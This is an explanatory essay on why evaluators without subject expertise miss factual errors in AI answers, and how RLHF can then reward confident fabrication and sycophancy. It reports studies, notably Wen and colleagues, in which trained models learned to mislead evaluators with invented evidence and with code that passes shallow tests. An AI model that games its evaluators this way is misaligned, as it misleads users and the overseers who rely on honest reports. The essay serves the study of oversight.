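# Catching factual errors in AI answers when the evaluator is not an expert

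## Why checking an answer takes knowledge of its subject

A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to reply to questions and instructions. The companies that build these models rely on people to rate the replies during training and testing. Often the rater is a non-expert evaluator, someone who rates or checks an answer without trained knowledge of its subject. That may be good enough for a recipe or a thank-you letter. It is less clear that it is good enough for a question about drug doses or contract law, where prose that looks competent can contain a factual error (a false claim about the world that the answer states or clearly implies). Researchers have proposed several ways to address this problem, including paying experts, supplying sources, having a second model argue the other side, and automating the fact-checking.

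### One answer with five faults

Suppose that a man in an imaginary country rents a room in a house where the owner also lives. He moves out without paying the last month's rent. The owner keeps his whole deposit, telling him only that the carpet is stained. The man explains all this to a chatbot and asks whether he can get the money back, and how long he has to try. The reply:

> You can recover the full deposit. Under section 12 of the Residential Tenancies Act, a landlord who wants to keep any part of a deposit must send an itemised list of the damage within 30 days of the move. Yours sent no list, so she has lost the right to keep anything. The Court of Appeal confirmed this rule in *Harlow v. Dent* (2009). You have six years to bring a claim. *The Renter's Handbook*, the standard work on the subject, advises claiming interest as well.

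| In the answer | The fault | What a lookup turns up |
|---|---|---|
| *Harlow v. Dent* | Invented citation: no court decided such a case | No such case in the published decisions |
| Six years to claim | Outdated rule: parliament cut the limit to two years in 2022 | Two years in the current statute, six on many older web pages |
| The 30-day list | True rule, wrong case: section 12 protects tenants, and a man who shares a house with its owner is a lodger | Section 12, worded just as in the answer |
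| Silence about the unpaid rent | Omitted exception: any owner may take unpaid rent out of a deposit | Nothing, because there is no sentence to look up |
| *The Renter's Handbook* | Poor source taken as authoritative: the publisher sells help with deposit claims | The book, with the advice in it |

The country, its law and the answer are invented, and the sorting of the faults is illustrative and doesn't come from a published study. Some faults would be sorted differently in another field or with a better search tool. For instance, a good legal database flags provisions that parliament has amended, which would make the outdated time limit much easier to catch.

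A careful checker with a search engine and no legal training will find that *Harlow v. Dent* does not exist. Whether they catch the error in the time limit depends on which page comes up first and whether they suspect that a rule stated on so many pages might have changed. Looking up the 30-day list does harm, because the checker sees that the wording matches section 12 and becomes more confident in the answer. Only someone who already knows that the law treats lodgers and tenants differently would think to ask which of the two this man is.

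The omission of the unpaid rent exception is even harder to catch, because checking the answer sentence by sentence doesn't reveal it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes a language model's ability to judge whether a solution is correct from its ability to list all the acceptable solutions, and shows that the lists models write are incomplete. The paper tests models, not people, but people also seem to need different skills to recognise an error and to notice an omission. If somebody who knew about the rent exception pointed it out, the checker could confirm it in a minute or two. This is part of the appeal of debate, in which two models argue about an answer before a judge.

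The invented case is the easiest error to catch, but it matters least here because removing it would not change the advice. The man would still believe that he is owed the full deposit under a statute that does not cover him, and that he has four more years to claim it than he really does.

### When checking is easier than answering

Many tasks, but not all, are far easier to check than to do. A reader can compare a quotation with the cited page in a minute, though finding the passage may have taken the writer an afternoon. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, uses sudoku as an example: solving one takes many trials, while checking a filled-in grid is trivial. A small sum is also quick to check, but Wei points out that adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to verify as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an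 essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a novel diet in a few seconds ("Eat only bison and broccoli") that would take years to test.

Much of the hope for training models on human judgement rests on the assumption, stated in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), that for many tasks people care about, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The paper makes an exception for questions with only a few possible outcomes, such as yes or no, because a bare "yes" gives the evaluator nothing to work with except the original question. It suggests asking for an explanation as well, since judging an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one. That remedy doesn't help with the deposit answer, because the explanation is what misleads. The statute is real, the wording is right, and the conclusion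 follows if the man is a tenant.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a more formal account of when checking an answer is easier than producing one. If a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can also check a candidate by comparing the two. Someone who can only check has to try possible answers until one passes. If *S* is the set of all possible answers and *A* the set of correct ones, this takes about |*S*| / |*A*| checks on average. When only one of a vast number of possible strings is correct, the number of checks is enormous, and generating an answer is much harder than verifying one (strictly, this depends on P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems with quickly checkable solutions have no quick method of solution). The number of checks falls as the number of correct answers grows. If correct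 answers make up a fixed share of all possible ones, the number of checks is a constant and may be small.

Producing a correct answer can then be easier than deciding whether a particular borderline answer is correct. The paper compares this to a dartboard, which is easier to hit if it is bigger, though its exact edge can still be difficult to draw. The argument is about computation and implies nothing directly about human readers, but it fits legal and medical questions rather well. There are thousands of acceptable ways to advise the man about his deposit, and some differ only slightly from advice that would be wrong for him but right for someone in a slightly different situation.

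Preparation can make an answer easier to check. Wei's examples are an answer key, which makes any proposed solution to a competition problem trivial to check, and a set of test cases, which spares a programmer from reading code line by line. An expert's training works a little like a partial answer key. A housing lawyer reading the deposit answer already has a short list of things to settle (tenant or lodger, any rent owing, current time limit) and can go through it quickly. A non-expert has the same text and search engine but lacks that list. Whether an answer is easier to check than to produce therefore depends on who is checking as well as on the question.

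Checkers who don't know the subject miss errors mainly because they can't tell which claims matter or which sources to trust. Nobody checks every statement in a long answer, and a checker without training will tend to pick the ones that look easy to check, such as names, dates and citations, whether or not the conclusion depends on them. When one page gives two years and another gives six, the checker needs some sense of how statutes, guides and websites rank in authority to decide between them.

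Some experimental evidence concerns facts in particular, though it again comes from models. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes facts from computational problems, whose solutions may be hard to find and easy to check, and from aesthetic judgements, in which people recognise quality they could not produce. For facts, it compares recognising with recalling. The researchers trained eight open models, two sizes from each of four families, on invented facts such as the cure for a non-existent disease. The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it unprompted. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they also kept the ability to verify longer than the ability to produce.

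That is encouraging for anyone who hopes checking is the easier job, but the same paper adds two qualifications. First, a false answer is harder to reject when it is more plausible. Banana, for example, is much easier to rule out as the French capital than London is, and an expert-level answer with a mistake in it is closer to the London example. Second, facts can change. When the researchers retrained a model on a new answer to an old question, it gave the new answer if asked openly, but when asked to verify, it still confirmed the old answer as well as the new one. The new training text had not stated that the old answer was now wrong, and Davidson and colleagues note that real updates rarely include such a statement either. A human checker who searches the web for the six-year limit has the same problem, because many pages were right when they were published and few retract the outdated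 information.

### GPQA: experts against non-experts with the web

The usual reference for how much training in a field adds when everyone has internet access is GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a set of test questions that Rein and colleagues released in 2023. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-option questions and deliberately made them hard to answer by searching. Other people who held a doctorate in the relevant field, or were working towards one, chose the right option 65% of the time. Highly skilled people from outside the field chose it 34% of the time, although they spent over 30 minutes on average and could use the web freely.

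Blind guessing on four options gives 25%. Capable non-experts who searched for half an hour therefore beat chance by about nine percentage points, while people with the training beat it by forty. The non-experts scored this low even though the correct answer was among the options and they only had to recognise it.

The result has limits as a measure of everyday checking. The question writers set out to defeat search engines, so the gap applies to a certain kind of hard question, not to what people typically ask a chatbot. All the questions come from the natural sciences. Picking one option from four is also probably easier than finding the flaw in a page of advice, since the test-taker knows that exactly one option is right. Experts with the right training disagreed with the official answer on about a third of the questions, which is some reason not to treat one expert's verdict as the truth.

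Model developers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions. According to Vals AI, a firm that publishes test results for models, a question was included if the expert validators had answered it correctly and at most one of three non-experts had. This rule limits the non-expert score on Diamond to at most a third; the 34% is the non-expert score on the full set. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when GPQA came out, and *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports that later models have improved on that substantially.

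Models now answer questions that capable non-experts, with time and the web, could not. Suppose a model scores 96% on GPQA Diamond, getting about eight of the 198 questions wrong. A non-expert looking for those eight errors would have to use the same methods that led most non-experts to the wrong answer on each question in the set, so they would usually be wrong when they disagreed with the model.

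### Over-reliance, mistakes and lies

An evaluator in that position will be tempted to accept whatever the model produces. Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output or advice when it is wrong. Even diligent people can do this, because it is sensible to trust a system that is nearly always right when checking it is slow. But that habit leads them to accept the occasional errors that checking is meant to catch. Stein's *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, a commentary whose byline also credits ChatGPT and other AI tools, describes two ways this happens. Some users do not know what a good answer would look like. Others never learn that anything has gone wrong, so they have no reason to look again. Both might be true of the man with the deposit until a court rejected his claim.

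The false statements in his answer could be mistakes or lies. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) offers definitions that avoid most questions about what a machine intends. Under these definitions, an AI system is honest if it states only what it believes, and truthful if what it states is true. A falsehood is a lie if some process selected it because it benefits the speaker, giving little or no weight to whether it is true. The six-year limit could easily be a mistake that the model picked up from old web pages. The recommendation of *The Renter's Handbook* might also be a mistake, or it might be there because somebody tuned the chatbot to sell the publisher's services.

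An evaluator who wants to know whether a legal time limit is two years or six has to compare the model's answer with the current law. Knowing why the model wrote "six" does not help, because the words on the screen are the same whatever the cause. Evans and colleagues expect this comparison to get harder for people as AI systems improve. They suggest that, at the extreme, a human judge might be like a hunter-gatherer assessing the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs.

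A mistake can fall anywhere in an answer, including places where the reader would notice it, but falsehoods that some process has selected because readers accepted them will tend to fall where readers do not notice them.

### Training and supervision beyond the evaluator's knowledge

Selection of that kind could happen because of how developers use ratings. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Training needs far more ratings than people could supply, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would rate an answer, and then use its scores to train the main model. Leike and colleagues describe this as separating *what* to achieve, which the reward model learns from people, from *how* to achieve it, which the main model works out for itself. In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*,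 Leike argues that models take on harder tasks as they improve, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not rise with them. He expects RLHF to start failing around the point where the models' tasks become too hard for people to evaluate reliably.

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems reliably on tasks that their supervisors cannot judge unaided. The meaning has shifted somewhat since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) described the problem as a shortage of checking time. In its example, the user of an office-cleaning robot could judge the robot's work properly by inspecting the office closely for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the developer relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot may learn to hide the mess under the rug. *Measuring Progress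 on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) instead defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. More time would not necessarily help with this problem, much as half an hour of searching did not help most people with GPQA. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which compares the two definitions, reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such oversight methods in production.

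Researchers can tell whether a method of supervision has worked only if someone involved can tell whether the answers are right. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a solution she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model, aiming for judgements that match the experts'. Bowman and colleagues set out a version of this, then tried a simplified form of it. In the full version, the experts may not help the non-experts in any way, even through existing written materials. At the end of each round, the experts assess how well the non-experts did.

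Medical advice is the standard example. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also on much that is outdated, debunked or uninformed. The challenge is for people with no medical training to get only the sound advice out of it, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. As an obvious first attempt, Bowman and colleagues suggest asking the model in many different ways and keeping only the answers that it gives consistently and backs with reasonable-sounding evidence, but they note that this is not guaranteed to work. An outdated rule repeated in many old sources could well pass this test.

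A commenter on Cotra's proposal thought the problem was much older than AI. A business owner who needs a contract knows what she wants but not the law, and her lawyer has the opposite problem. The commenter guessed that an owner with legal training would usually get a much better contract, and that centuries of practice had not produced a good solution for owners without it.

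## How errors that evaluators miss shape a model's training

### From a pair of answers to a trained model

A developer who wants a chatbot to give better legal advice might start by asking it the lodger's question twice. One reply is the confident answer that he will get his full deposit back. The other is more careful. It explains that his rights depend on whether the law treats him as a tenant or a lodger, that the owner can probably keep the unpaid rent either way, and that he should look up the time limit. An evaluator reads both replies and picks the one they think is better, and this choice is called a preference label. An evaluator without legal training may well choose the confident reply, because it names a statute and a deadline, while the careful one leaves the man with more to do.

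The label records which reply won and nothing about the reason. After collecting thousands of labels, the developer trains the reward model on them, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard way of turning paired comparisons into scores. The reward model gives each reply a score *r*, and the formula converts the difference between two scores into the chance that an evaluator prefers reply A to reply B:

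> P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reply that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these chances fit the evaluators' labels as closely as possible.

In the last step, the main model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They also use other kinds of training, and some replace part of the human labels with AI judgements, which have their own problems. But nobody in this process checks the replies against the statute unless the evaluator did so before choosing between them.

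Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training raises the score, and developers hope that approval and correctness rise with it.

### Why more ratings don't cure a shared bias

An evaluator who is tired or clicks the wrong button does fairly little harm. Suppose that 90% of evaluators prefer reply A, but one click in five records the opposite of what the evaluator meant. A then wins 74% of the comparisons instead of 90% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). In the formula, its lead shrinks from 2.2 points to about 1, but A still leads, and more labels can make the developer more certain of this. In practice a pair may get only one label, so the averaging happens across many similar pairs, which works as long as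 the mistakes have nothing in common.

Mistakes with a common cause do not cancel out. Suppose that evaluators who see a confident false reply next to a hedged true one choose the false one 60% of the time. With a hundred labels, the developer might take this for noise. With ten thousand, the reward model fits the preference precisely and scores the confident false reply about 0.4 points higher than the true one. Training then makes the main model sound more confident wherever that raises its reward, including on questions that no evaluator has seen. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), if the reward favours length and confidence over accuracy, the model shifts towards detailed fabrications.

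A small bias also matters more in training than it would in a survey, because the training algorithm searches many possible replies for those that score well, and a reply can score well by being good or by having whatever feature evaluators overvalue. Wen and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less accurate once somebody optimises for it.

### What evaluators reward besides truth

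*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) estimated how much each of ten types of error lowers people's overall rating of a text. One group of crowdworkers marked the errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by models. A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought mattered. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most. Factual errors also lowered it, but by much less.

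In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to write either assertively or cautiously. The researchers checked a subset of 300 examples themselves for each type of error, as a stand-in for expert judgement. Crowdworkers reported too few factual errors overall, especially in assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary outputs, whereas the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

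Assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that better answers may simply sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't establish that evaluators reward assertiveness itself. They also acknowledge that their own checks are not strictly unbiased. The finding about missed errors is more worrying for training than the correlation, because the researchers had explicitly asked the evaluators to look for factual errors. The models date from 2023, but the weakness is in the readers, and there is no obvious reason they would have lost it since.

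A friendly manner seems to have a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State news release (McVerry, 2026), describes an experiment in which 477 people each put a health question to a chatbot that gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. They found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Each participant judged only one chatbot, so the study measured belief rather than preference between replies, but an evaluator who believes a false claim has no reason to mark it down.

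Evaluators may also reward agreement with the user. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a user's mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of replies from a public dataset of human preferences. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the reply people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

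The same study found sycophancy in all five of the AI assistants it tested, which are now several generations old. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The link between human ratings and sycophancy is less straightforward than these findings suggest. When Sharma and colleagues optimised replies more strongly against the reward model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. When they added a statement to the conversation that the user wanted truthful answers, the replies that the reward model scored highest were more truthful than before. The reward model could apparently distinguish true replies from false ones to some extent, but its scores also depended on other things.

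More recent work suggests that the bias towards agreement is smaller than it had seemed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, and they graded replies in three sets of human preferences with this in mind. In the set that Sharma and colleagues had used, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In the rest, the two replies were equally agreeable. Excluding these ties, people preferred the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time. The figure was nearly the same for Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' replies, and about 52% for a third set, collected from people in five countries.

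Much of that preference was for agreement with valid claims. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points, while evaluators in the five-country set slightly favoured the less agreeable one. An AI model did the grading, although it matched human judgements in about 92% of test cases. On this evidence, how much agreement evaluators reward depends on who they are and what the developer asks them to do, so a general liking for flattery is too simple an explanation for what models learn. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a source of sycophancy unrelated to ratings. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models.

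Ratings cannot correct an error that the evaluators themselves believe. TruthfulQA, a test set from 2021, consists of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. A model trained on web text could pick up the same misconceptions, and an evaluator who shared them would approve its answers. Even so, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that RLHF and related methods have reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in models' answers. One possible reason is that popular misconceptions are well documented, so anyone who looks one up finds the correction. An evaluator who looks up the six-year time limit is less certain to find the correction.

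### When a guess beats "I don't know"

Evaluators who miss errors also affect whether a model admits ignorance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators approve 90% of true answers and 30% of replies that say "I don't know". They catch a share *d* of false answers and approve the remaining 1 − *d*. A model that has a 20% chance of being right can expect a guess to win approval with probability

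> 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × (1 − d) = 0.98 − 0.8d

Evaluators approve "I don't know" 30% of the time, so a guess wins approval more often unless they catch more than 85% of errors (*d* > 0.85). If they catch half of all errors, they approve a guess 58% of the time, nearly twice as often as "I don't know."

| Model's chance of being right | Share of errors evaluators must catch before "I don't know" does better |
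|---|---|
| 0% (pure invention) | 70% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 20% | 85% |
| 30% | 96% |
| More than a third | No share is enough |

When evaluators catch fewer than 70% of errors, a model does better to invent an answer than to say "I don't know", even if it has no chance of being right. At the other end of the table, a model that is right 40% of the time does better to guess even if evaluators catch every error, because they dislike "I don't know" so much. Developers could also try to reduce that dislike. If evaluators approved 60% of such replies, a model with a 20% chance of being right would do better to guess only when they caught fewer than 47.5% of errors, down from 85%. The model would still do better to answer whenever its chance of being right was above two-thirds. Hosking and colleagues measured a heavy penalty for refusals, which suggests that untrained evaluators don't approve that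 many.

Kalai and colleagues show that models have an incentive to guess even when the marking contains no errors. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined mark this way. In the tenth, WildBench, an AI model grades replies on a ten-point scale, but the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply containing false statements.

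False guesses originate before any human rating, when developers train a model to reproduce the patterns of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage produces errors even if the text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked an open model for Kalai's own birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Later training can teach a model to say "I don't know" in such cases, or it can reward guessing, which then persists.

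*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats this explanation and the one that points to human feedback as complementary, which seems right. They do suggest different repairs, however. If human evaluators miss errors, developers need better evaluators or better tools for them. If the scoring is at fault, they can change the scoring. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question that it should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and then marking accordingly: one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know", and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong one. For a model whose chance of being right is *p*, the expected score of an answer is

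> p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of one point, 75% to three points and 90% to nine. (The paper prints a penalty of two for the 75% threshold, which looks like a slip.) Some national exams have used similar penalties. Because the instructions state the threshold, a model can be cautious when the penalty is high and still take a guess when there is none.

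The rule depends on a marker who knows the right answer. Suppose the marker catches only a share *d* of false answers and gives the others a full point. By the same calculation, answering now scores better on average than abstaining whenever *p* is greater than 1 − (1 − *t*)/*d*. If the marker misses half the errors, a rule meant to stop the model from answering below 75% confidence stops it only below 50%, and a rule meant to stop it below 50% never does. Benchmarks usually come with an answer key, although Kalai and colleagues note that AI models grade some of them and may occasionally mark a bluff as correct. The lodger's question has no key, and a developer who had one would not face the problem of the non-expert evaluator.

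Models have improved since the early studies, but they still make false claims. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports on Halluhard, a test with 950 opening questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, research and programming, each with two follow-up questions. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, gave false or unsupported information in about 30% of cases, compared with around 60% without search. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5. On the research questions, search reduced the rate at which its references failed a check from 38.6% to 7%, but its content still failed a check against the source 29.5% of the time, down from 83.9%. These figures don't show whether human ratings caused the errors, but they suggest that an evaluator who only confirms that a cited source exists would now miss most of them.

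### Training on ratings, and what it did to the evaluators

Wen and colleagues ran the whole process and measured whether evaluators got worse at judging the model's answers. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem. The researchers knew which answers were right because several people without time limits had agreed on the answers to the passage questions, and an existing set of tests showed whether a program worked.

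For question answering, the researchers trained Llama 2, a small open model with seven billion parameters, against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other from general votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They observed that most people checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so they used the two simplest existing tests as the reward.

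The evaluators then judged answers from before and after this training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering, including teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes per question and could read the passage. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes per program and could run it. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

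| Task and reward | Rise in approval after training | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

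Approval rose in every case, while the share of correct answers barely changed. With the reward model trained on judgements of arguments, the evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of questions with two possible answers, more often than if they had guessed at random. In the guessing arithmetic, the share of errors that evaluators catch was fixed, but in this experiment it fell from 59% to 35% with one reward model and from 53% to 30% with the other (last column). If something similar happens in ordinary training, guessing becomes more rewarding as training goes on. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because the model had no option of saying "I don't know".

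The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were generally more consistent, and their evidence, some of it invented, looked more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that evaluators thought of. The model did this without being asked to deceive anyone. A detector based on a model's internal activity did little better than chance here, although it had been almost perfect at spotting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

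Wen and colleagues checked some alternative explanations. The evaluators had not become lazy, since they used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model. The result was also not due to a few gullible people, because error rates rose for 71% or 76% of the evaluators on the questions, depending on the reward model, and for 90% on the programs.

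The time limit is a more serious objection. An ordinary reader needs perhaps 15 minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens, so an evaluator with three minutes had to skim it and might have caught some of the missed errors with more time. The researchers reply that much of the feedback developers use comes from untrained people who spend about a minute. That is a fair defence if the experiment is meant to reflect common practice, but it leaves open whether evaluators with more time would be misled as often. Lacking time is also not quite the same as lacking legal training.

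The programming result is also weaker evidence about human ratings than it first appears, because the training signal came from a pair of automatic tests. That signal correlated with the evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 against 0.63), but evaluating code is still different from evaluating facts. The question task is closer to the subject, but its passage contained everything needed to settle a question, and an evaluator of the deposit answer has no such passage.

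Both models were small even when the study appeared, and far larger ones are in use now. However, a further training run suggests that they were capable of improving at the tasks, so persuasion was not their only way to a higher score. When the researchers trained the models on whether their answers were correct, the answers became correct more often, and the wrong ones misled evaluators far less. For ordinary questions, judging correctness usually takes expert evaluators working without a time limit, which Wen and colleagues consider too expensive for large-scale training.

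## The case for paying experts to check

If evaluators miss errors because they lack knowledge, the direct remedy is for developers to hire experts, even though experts are expensive. Companies pay accountants to audit their books and engineers to inspect their bridges, and AI advice about drug doses or court deadlines arguably deserves the same care.

Developers can record an expert's knowledge and reuse it, which strengthens the case for paying experts. A lawyer's rating covers only one reply, but if she writes down what any good reply to the lodger's question has to contain, a model can apply her list to ten thousand replies, including replies from models that don't exist yet. The cheaper proposals also need experts at some point, to establish whether sources, debates or automated checks work.

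### Ratings, reference answers and rubrics

Experts can rate answers directly, as non-experts do in RLHF. They can also write reference answers, which a program or a model compares with the AI's answers. Reference answers work well for a question with one short answer, such as the length of a time limit, and less well for advice, where a good reply may look nothing like the expert's. Or experts can write a rubric, a list of things a reply should or should not do, each worth some number of points. A model then decides which items apply to the reply.

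These methods take different amounts of expert time. Suppose a lawyer needs ten minutes to rate a reply and an hour to write a rubric for a question. The rubric saves time if there are more than six replies to the same question, and a model may write dozens during training. If a question comes up only once, writing the rubric takes six times as long as rating the reply.

*ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) was an early project that produced both ratings and reference answers. It recruited people with formal education in a field and at least three years of work experience in it. They wrote 2,177 questions across 32 fields, such as whether a court may consider illegally obtained evidence that points directly to the defendant's guilt. Six systems answered the questions: Bing Chat and five systems built on GPT-4. Then 484 experts assessed the answers to their own questions, marking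 each sentence on a five-step scale from "definitely correct" to "definitely incorrect". They also edited the answers, doing their best to ensure that every claim was true.

The experts marked just over half of the sentences as definitely correct. In many fields they marked more than 85% as at least probably correct, so a good share of their verdicts were "probably", even though they were specialists reading answers to questions they had chosen themselves. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that it is hard to judge facts confidently in a short time.

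Only one expert judged each sentence. As a check, the researchers labeled the answers to 60 questions in engineering and 60 in medicine, two fields they knew. For most kinds of label, they agreed with the experts more than 85% of the time. They also considered splitting sentences into single statements, which would have located errors more precisely, but decided it would cost too much.

### How HealthBench scores a reply

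HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics on a much larger scale. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar test in Chinese, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the physicians came from 60 countries and that the conversations cover 26 specialties. Some questions are highly technical. In one example, reproduced in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), an emergency physician asks about current recommendations for treating cardiac arrest in hospital, including how deep chest compressions should be and how often to give certain drugs.

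Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. Positive points are for things a reply should do and negative points for things it should avoid. A model, GPT-4.1, decides separately for each criterion whether it applies to the reply. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the formula, which in words is:

> score = (points of all criteria that apply) / (sum of all positive points)

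The same formula would work for law. Here is an invented rubric for the lodger's question, applied to the confident reply that he will get his full deposit back and to the careful reply, which a non-expert might pass over.

| Criterion | Points | Confident reply | Careful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that his rights depend on whether he is a tenant or a lodger | +10 | 0 | 10 |
| Mentions that the owner may take unpaid rent out of the deposit | +8 | 0 | 8 |
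| Gives the two-year time limit | +7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cites a case that does not exist | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Total, out of 30 | | −3 | 23 |
| Score | | −0.10 | 0.77 |

The rubric reverses the likely preference of an untrained evaluator and catches the missing rent exception. But the lawyer did not think of *The Renter's Handbook*, so the confident reply loses no points for recommending a poor source. The point values are also a matter of judgement. If the penalty for the invented case were four points instead of eight, the confident reply would score slightly above zero. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench on this point, arguing that its weights were set by hand without a transparent rationale or a formal link to medical evidence.

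The score also depends on whether GPT-4.1 applies the criteria as a physician would. OpenAI tested this on 34 "consensus" criteria, general items that many conversations share, using 60,896 grades from physicians and measuring agreement by macro-F1. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the model's "met" verdicts that physicians agreed with and the share of physicians' "met" verdicts that the model reproduced. Macro-F1 is the average of that score and the equivalent one for "not met". *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.709 for OpenAI's test and 0.707 for its own repeat of the test on a sample. If both verdicts were equally common and the model erred equally in both directions, these scores would mean agreement on about 71% of grades, compared with 50% for coin flips.

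That agreement is modest, though The Decoder reports that doctors agreed with each other about as often. The comparison is favorable to the model but casts some doubt on the standard, since physicians evidently often reached different verdicts on the same reply and criterion. Part of the problem is wording, and *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that a criterion such as "does not overstate certainty" leaves the grader to decide what counts as overstating. A criterion that names a specific drug dose should be easier to apply, but the agreement figure covers only the shared criteria, and physicians wrote most of the others for a single conversation.

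Rubrics do seem to be as reusable as promised. *Does the Citation Matter?* applied HealthBench's criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. GPT-4.1 did all 41,180 gradings, and no physician had to write a new rubric.

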